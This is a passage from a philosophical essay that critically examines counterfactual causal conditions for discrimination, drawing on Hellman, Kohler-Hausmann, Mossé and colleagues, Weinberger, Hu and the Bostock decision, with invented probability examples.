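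It doesn't follow that Hans discriminated against Andrea, because meeting the condition is not sufficient for discrimination. But Loi and colleagues chose Andrea as someone who fits Lippert-Rasmussen's definition and doesn't meet their condition. If he does meet it, they need some other reason to deny that he is a victim of discrimination. Many real cases of mistaken identity are probably similar. Suppose a landlord turns away a Sikh man after mistaking him for a Muslim. The man would probably have got the flat if he had been a white Christian, so he meets the condition too.

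The obvious fix is to consider one attribute at a time. An act would be wrongful sex discrimination only if the treatment or its probability would have been different had the person's sex been different, and the same would hold for other attributes such as race and nationality. The US Supreme Court uses a similar test, telling courts in a 2020 decision quoted by Mossé and colleagues to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". Andrea could then complain, at most, of discrimination by nationality, which is close to what Loi and colleagues want to say.

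However, this repair fails if an employer hires only white men and a black woman applies. He would still have rejected her if she had been a black man or a white woman, so changing one attribute at a time makes no difference, even though she is clearly a victim of discrimination. The original rule gives the right result if white men count as a socially salient group, since she would have got the job if she had been a white man.

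We could treat race and sex as a single attribute. But if we do the same with nationality and sex, Andrea meets the condition again, because Hans would have considered a German man. Loi and colleagues would need a sociological reason to allow the first combination but not the second. Even with such a reason, they would have shown only that Andrea did not suffer sex discrimination, and his nationality would still have made a difference.

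### Hellman and the lottery

On Hellman's definition, a person or policy discriminates directly by treating one person differently from another on the basis of a trait that the first has or lacks. A policy discriminates indirectly if it has a disparate impact on people with one trait compared with people with another. Neither kind is wrong by definition. Hellman holds that discrimination is wrong when it is demeaning. An act is demeaning if it expresses, by society's conventions, that someone is less worthy of concern than others, and if it comes from someone with power over them or a higher status.

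Loi and colleagues test this theory on an imaginary lottery. For two years, large corporations have used an unbiased draw to choose their top managers. Each draw is between the two best candidates, a man and a woman who are equally good. Men have won 60% of the draws. Loi and colleagues think that, intuitively, this is not wrongful discrimination.

Loi, Nappo and Viganò do not say how many draws there were, and how surprising the figure is depends heavily on that number. The table compares a fair draw with one rigged to give men a 60% chance.

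| | Fair draw | Rigged draw |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that men win at least 6 of 10 draws | 38% | 63% |
| Chance that men win at least 60 of 100 draws | 3% | 54% |
| A woman's chance of winning a draw | 50% | 40% |
| Her chance if she had been the man in the draw | 50% | 60% |

After ten draws, we can infer very little from the winners about whether the lottery is fair. After a hundred, we should probably inspect it. But a fair lottery and a rigged one can produce exactly the same list of winners, and K-discrimination still distinguishes them, since a woman's sex affects her chances only in the rigged one. This is a strength of the condition, provided that it uses the chances before the draw, as in the accidental version of SUNDIAL.

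Loi and colleagues argue that two ways Hellman could explain why the fair lottery is not wrongful discrimination both rely on a counterfactual condition. She could deny that the lottery has a disparate impact, because disparate impact depends on a procedure's long-run tendency and not on its results so far. They answer that this makes disparate impact a matter of whether group membership influences the outcome. Or she could accept that there is a disparate impact but say that it isn't demeaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* gives some support to the claim that there is a disparate impact, since it likens disparate impact to a measure that only compares the percentage of favourable predictions in each group. Loi and colleagues answer that the lottery would be demeaning if someone rigged it for men, and that rigging it means letting sex influence the outcome.

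This leaves out the first part of Hellman's definition, which already seems to contain a causal condition. Treating people differently on the basis of a trait presumably means doing so because of it, and no woman loses a fair draw because she is a woman. Thomsen's definition of direct discrimination, loosely based on Lippert-Rasmussen's, also requires group membership to cause the difference in treatment. Thomsen says this is necessary to exclude chance results in a lottery. The dilemma therefore concerns only indirect discrimination.

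Even there, Hellman can look at long-run tendencies without accepting K-discrimination. A long-run test excludes the fair lottery but includes Aetastopia, where men and women will get parole at different rates for as long as their ages differ. K-discrimination excludes both cases. Under the General Act on Equal Treatment, which also concerns tendencies, an apparently neutral rule is indirect discrimination if it is "liable to" put people at a particular disadvantage and has no adequate justification.

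The argument about demeaning treatment shows only that rigging is one way to make a lottery demeaning. Loi and colleagues need to show that treatment is never demeaning in Hellman's sense unless group membership influences the outcome, and one example can't establish that. Suppose an employer covers the walls of a workshop with degrading pictures of women. Everyone works under the same pictures, and a woman there would still have worked under them if she had been a man. The German act can count such a display as harassment, which it treats as a form of discrimination. Loi and colleagues could reply that the treatment includes the humiliation, which a man would not have suffered in the same way. That is plausible, but then we have to know what is demeaning before we can apply their condition.

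A theory can also require causation without requiring a counterfactual difference. Hellman (2016) argues in *Defending Two Concepts of Discrimination* that we can judge some discrimination by what the victim is entitled to, without comparing her treatment with anyone else's. One of her examples is a right to have the government ignore one's race. If a university violates this right, the wrong is that race played a role in its decision, and the comparison with other applicants only draws attention to it. Race or sex can play a role without changing anybody's chances, as when the haulage firm rejected a woman on two grounds. Someone who accepts a right of this kind can still say that the firm discriminated, and can explain that a fair lottery is not discriminatory because sex plays no role in the draw.

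## Whether race and sex can be variables in a causal model

Every test discussed so far changes a person's race or sex in a model and works out what follows. Some critics think this step makes no sense. The legal scholar and sociologist Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that race is not a trait we could change while leaving the rest of the person unchanged.

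Kohler-Hausmann is a social constructionist about race. On this view, racial categories come from slavery, colonisation, immigration law and segregation rather than biology. These turned certain physical features into markers of status, and to be black in America is partly to have a certain place in that system. The constitutive objection is that someone's neighbourhood, schooling and treatment by others help to make up their race, so they are not simply effects of it.

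Many statisticians object to treating race as a cause because nobody can change a person's race in practice. Kohler-Hausmann thinks researchers can work around that, for example by sending employers identical applications under different names. The deeper problem is the philosopher James Woodward's requirement that we be able to describe coherently what intervening on a cause would involve, and to separate, at least in thought, the effects of changing it from those of whatever changes along with it. Smoking meets the requirement because we know what an experiment that made people smoke would look like, even though no ethics board would allow it. Kohler-Hausmann thinks race doesn't meet it, and compares race to being Germany rather than Uruguay. If we take away a country's language, history and institutions to isolate the effect of its being Germany, nothing remains to have an effect.

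Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu have proposed replacing causal diagrams with constitutive ones, which show what a category such as sex consists of. Loi and colleagues see no need for this because they think we can often separate one aspect of race or sex from another and ask how the first affects the second.

### Clara's twelve papers

Whether a claim of discrimination succeeds depends on which comparison we make. In an example from *Mutatis Mutandis*, a university awards tenure on the number of publications alone. It denies tenure to Clara and Mike, who have 12 papers each, and grants it to Vincent, who has 18. Clara is a mother, and parenthood tends to slow women's academic careers more than men's. Her claim of discrimination fails if we compare her with Mike, but succeeds if Vincent is the man she would have been.

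Kohler-Hausmann objects to the comparison with Mike. She says it is nonsensical to ask someone to "Be the exact same unit *except for race*". Loi and colleagues instead change Clara's sex and let everything downstream of it change too, including her publications, so they compare her with someone like Vincent.

This avoids much of the objection. To compare Clara with Mike, we have to treat her publication record as separate from her sex, because we hold it fixed. When we compare her with Vincent, the record changes whether it is an effect of her sex or part of what it is to be a woman in academia, so we don't have to decide which it is.

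But we do have to say how much her number of papers would change. Suppose Clara has 12 papers and the university requires 15. If she published two fewer because she is a woman, she would have had 14 as a man and still been denied tenure. If she published six fewer, she would have had 18, which is enough. Clara meets the condition if being a man would have given her any better chance of reaching 15 papers, which seems likely. A court that wants to know whether she would have got tenure needs a better estimate of how many papers she would have had.

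### Assertive managers

Loi and colleagues make the same point about managers. Suppose assertiveness helps men succeed as managers more than it helps women. We should then ask how a woman manager would have done as a man, with her assertiveness adjusted as well, rather than how a man with exactly her traits would have done.

Some invented chances of promotion show the difference.

| | Woman | Man |
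|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 25% | 50% |
| Not assertive | 20% | 20% |

A woman who isn't assertive has a 20% chance of promotion, and so does a man who isn't assertive. Her sex therefore seems to make no difference if we hold assertiveness fixed. But suppose she would have had a 60% chance of being assertive if she had grown up as a man. Since assertive men have a 50% chance of promotion, her chance would then have been 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 20%, or 38%. A causal model can represent both the effect of sex on assertiveness and the effect of sex on how much assertiveness helps.

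This works because there is only one trait to adjust. Weinberger describes a harder case, a play based on the first presidential debate of 2016. A man played Hillary Clinton and a woman played Donald Trump, and both copied the original words and gestures. Many people in the audience reacted worse to the male Clinton than they had to the real one, and some wondered why he smiled so much. A fairer test might have him smile less, but people interpret almost any gesture differently in a man and a woman, so it is unclear where the adjustments should end. Weinberger concludes that in such cases we can hardly distinguish how Clinton would have fared as a man from how society treats male politicians in general. Loi and colleagues expect the modeller to identify the relevant variables as well as possible, but in this case no modeller could identify them all.

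### Could Frank have been someone else?

An older worry, going back to the philosopher Saul Kripke, is that some features are essential to a person. If being Jewish is essential to Frank, the job applicant in Loi and colleagues' example, then he is Jewish in every possible world where he exists. They reply by asking about people who share his upstream features, rather than about Frank himself.

Weinberger agrees that personal identity is irrelevant. The question is whether race can vary independently of a person's other features. According to the constitutive objection it can't, so the reply about Frank doesn't answer that objection. The more of Frank's features depend on his being Jewish, the fewer remain to match. If his schooling, friends, manner and career all depend on it, the comparison might be with almost anyone of his age who isn't Jewish, including many people who would never have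 applied for the job. K-discrimination would then be close to a simple difference between groups, and Loi and colleagues wanted to distinguish the two.

Features that come before a person's own race cause a different problem. Suppose a bank lends only to people who have inherited property, and 40% of white applicants and 10% of black applicants have done so. It turns down a black woman who inherited nothing. Her race did not cause her grandparents' poverty. If changing her race means changing only her appearance, she still inherits nothing, and the case resembles Aetastopia, where age differs between the sexes but sex doesn't influence age. If it means giving her white ancestors, her chance of a loan might rise to about 40%.

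Kohler-Hausmann gives an example with the same structure. We can't ask how Clinton's inauguration in 2017 would have affected the Washington Metro without also changing the election that came before it. Constructionists disagree about what race includes. Mossé and colleagues describe some theories that limit it to appearance and ancestry, and others that add social conditions such as housing and employment. Loi and colleagues therefore need a theory of what it is to belong to a race, not only a list of salient groups, because the verdict on the bank depends on that theory.

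### Societies with other norms

Loi and colleagues concede that some injustices to women would show up only in a comparison with a society that had completely different gender roles, or none. The restriction to nearby worlds excludes such comparisons, so Loi and colleagues accept that these injustices may be real but are not discrimination.

Suppose a hospital pays nurses badly because people think of nursing as women's work. Male and female nurses earn the same, so if we take the process to be the hospital's decision about pay, no nurse's sex makes a difference to their pay. A nurse might still say that the job would pay better if people did not associate it with women, but that claim is about a world very different from ours.

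Loi and colleagues give three reasons for excluding such worlds. One is that there would be no obvious place to stop. We might have to ask how a procedure would have turned out in a matriarchal society of hunter-gatherers. This problem is especially serious for them because their rule requires only one differing world. Almost any treatment would be different in some possible society, so everybody would meet the condition. But a critic could name a single distant world instead of admitting all of them. Mossé and colleagues report that Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan propose comparing people's opportunities with those they would have had without structural inequality. It is hard to estimate what the hospital would pay if nursing had no association with women, but it is also hard to estimate how many papers Clara would have published.

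They also argue that considering distant worlds would weaken the connection between discrimination and responsibility, since no employer can be expected to reorganise gender roles. Yet considering only nearby worlds doesn't guarantee that anyone is responsible either. Clara's university did not decide how couples divide childcare, and the company in Machinery did not make women shorter than men. Loi and colleagues also allow that discrimination can occur when no one involved can avoid it. A narrower test, which starts when the decision maker first perceives the person's race, would fit responsibility better, but it would exclude Machinery. And someone is sometimes responsible for a norm, as when a company requires women to wear high heels and could drop the requirement.

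Loi, Nappo and Viganò's remaining reason is that a narrow idea of discrimination gives policy narrow targets. They admit that this will appeal less to people who want to transform social relations, but reply that such people can call the wider wrongs unjust without calling them discrimination. This is sensible advice about how to use the word, but weaker support for the claim that the condition is conceptually necessary, since other people already use the word more widely. According to Mossé and colleagues, several legal theorists interpret anti-discrimination law as a way of regulating the harmful norms that make up categories such as race. The targets also may not be very narrow, because many ordinary selection rules meet the condition.

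### Race as a summary

The article has had little direct discussion, and the fullest published response seems to be a footnote in a paper by Mossé and colleagues. They cite the article as an argument that all objectionable discrimination requires race to cause worse treatment, but K-discrimination requires only different treatment. The rest of their paper is closely relevant, because they accept that social facts partly make up race and still treat race as a cause.

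Loi, Nappo and Viganò begin with modularity, a rule that causal models must satisfy. It requires that we can change each variable without changing any other, except through its effects. Suppose someone trains a bird to peck at anything red. A model can't contain both the colour red and the shade crimson as separate causes of the pecking, because nobody can change an object from red to blue without changing its shade. The solution is to use two models, one for shades and one for colours, with a rule called an alignment that assigns crimson and scarlet to red, and cyan and turquoise to blue. The alignment is causally consistent if corresponding changes in the two models have the same effects. Here they do, since changing crimson to cyan affects the pecking exactly as changing red to blue does.

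Race, they suggest, is like the colour, and a person's appearance, ancestry, name and education are like the shades. No single model has to change race while holding its parts fixed. This also explains experiments in which researchers send employers CVs that differ only in the name. In a well-known one, by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than black-sounding ones. Such an experiment measures an effect of race if

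$$P(C \mid do(R_1)) - P(C \mid do(R_2)) = P(C \mid do(V_1)) - P(C \mid do(V_2))$$

*C* is a callback, *R*₁ and *R*₂ are two races, *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the two versions of the CV, and *do* marks an intervention. The left side is the effect of changing race in the simpler model, and the right side is the effect of changing the CV.

The equation might not hold, because changing "Greg" to "Jamal" on a CV may have a different effect from changing Harvard to Howard, a historically black university. If so, race has no single effect, and researchers have to decide how to combine the different effects. Mossé and colleagues consider this partly a moral decision. Loi and colleagues don't need to combine the effects, since a difference in one nearby world is enough on their account. But they still have to decide which changes to a person count as a change of race.

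Mossé and colleagues then distinguish two kinds of discrimination. Attribute discrimination occurs only if a person would not have been treated worse had her race been different. Norm discrimination occurs only if she would not have been treated worse had race itself been constituted differently. They illustrate this with Oona, a child whose parents won't let her watch *Game of Thrones*. We can ask whether her parents would let her if she were an adult, or if childhood came with different norms.

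The first question corresponds to a nearby world, where the person changes category but the categories stay the same. The second corresponds to a more distant world, though perhaps only slightly more distant, because a single norm could change while the rest of society stayed the same. Loi and colleagues exclude even a change to one norm, because it would change the social meaning of the group. Mossé and colleagues allow both kinds of question and regard both as causal. So someone can accept a causal account of discrimination without restricting it to nearby worlds. That restriction has to rest on the three reasons above.

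### Signals

Weinberger defends causal tests in another way, arguing that researchers often change a signal of race rather than race itself. They set the signal to the value it would have had if the person had belonged to another group, and see whether the outcome changes. Kohler-Hausmann imagines a society in which Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the pavement for them. Being a Royal is a social status, not a matter of clothing. Weinberger replies that we can still give an ordinary person a cape and a stick and see whether people make way. He also compares police stops by day and by night. If officers can't see a driver's race in the dark, a larger racial disparity during the day is evidence that they use race in deciding whom to stop.

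Mossé and colleagues object that Weinberger has to count names, universities and social class as signals of race, not parts of it. That seems to leave only appearance and ancestry as race itself, the thin view that Kohler-Hausmann and Hu reject. Mossé and colleagues also cite evidence that a name can change how an employer reads everything else on a CV, so it may be impossible to change one signal in isolation. Weinberger accepts a limit of this kind, since whether a joke seems inappropriate at an interview may depend on the teller's race.

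Even where the signal test works, it usually holds qualifications fixed, on the moral assumption that an employer may take them into account. It therefore doesn't help Loi and colleagues with Clara's complaint, which is about how she came to have fewer papers.

### Bostock

In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court considered whether an employer who fires a man for being gay discriminates by sex. The majority said yes, because the employer would not have fired a woman who was attracted to men. The dissenters replied that the employer would have fired a woman who was attracted to women. The majority's comparison holds constant the sex of the people the man is attracted to, while the dissenters' holds constant his being gay.

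Mossé and colleagues show that a causal model can represent either view. Gender could have two values, with sexual orientation treated separately, or four values, which separate men and women who conform to gender norms from those who don't. With four values, having a partner of the same sex counts as not conforming, so a change of orientation is a change of gender. They think the choice depends partly on what makes discrimination wrong, which no experiment can settle.

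K-discrimination doesn't settle the case either. If sex influences whom people are attracted to, the employee would probably have been attracted to men had he been a woman, and would have kept his job. If being gay is a background trait that sex doesn't influence, he would have been a lesbian and lost it. We face the same choice in Machinery, where we could redraw a woman's height or keep her position relative to others of her sex. Gay people are presumably a socially salient group, so the employee meets the condition either way. But the legal question was whether he suffered sex discrimination, and to answer that we have to choose between the two assumptions.

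### Can the facts come first?

In an early workshop draft, *Discrimination, Causation, and Detecting Normative Phenomena*, Hu (2026) argues that choices of this kind are unavoidable. Hu disputes the idea that experts can first establish what race causes without moral assumptions, and that everyone else can then decide which of its effects are wrong.

Suppose we define discrimination as the effect of race on hiring that remains when we hold everything else fixed. Hu points out that we can always find another step between a cause and its effect. Even open prejudice works through something, such as the employer's distrust of an applicant. If we keep holding such steps fixed, eventually no effect remains, so nothing counts as discrimination. To decide which steps not to hold fixed, we need a view about which effects belong to race.

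Hu gives the example of a company that hires people whom its employees recommend, in a society where friendships are racially segregated. We could see the recommendations as one of the ways race affects hiring, or as a separate factor that happens to correlate with race. Hu argues that the data often fit both models, and that researchers choose between them partly based on moral and political views, such as views about who is responsible for racial inequality.

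Loi and colleagues avoid the first difficulty because they hold fixed only what group membership doesn't influence, so they don't have to separate direct effects from indirect ones. The second difficulty does apply to them, since they need to know whether an applicant's race influences who recommends her. It seems fairly clear that it does if friendships are segregated, because as a member of another race she would probably have had different friends, and so different chances of a recommendation. When data fit two models equally well, more data or a different kind of study might decide between them, so it doesn't follow that only a moral judgement can. Hu's argument is more convincing for the bank that lends only to people with inherited property, because more data about the applicants wouldn't settle whether a person's ancestors are part of her race.

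Hu also worries about requiring people to show that race caused a disparity before they can call it discrimination. A finding that race did not cause a difference in police stops would then end the discussion. People who find the stops demeaning would have to dispute the statistics first, and few of them can. This worry applies directly to Loi and colleagues, since they want their condition to limit which claims of discrimination are justified. They could reply that the stops may still be unjust under another name. Researchers who find no effect might also have treated an officer's suspicion as separate from the driver's race and held it fixed. K-discrimination does not allow that if race influences whom officers find suspicious, so such a finding would not show that the condition is not met.
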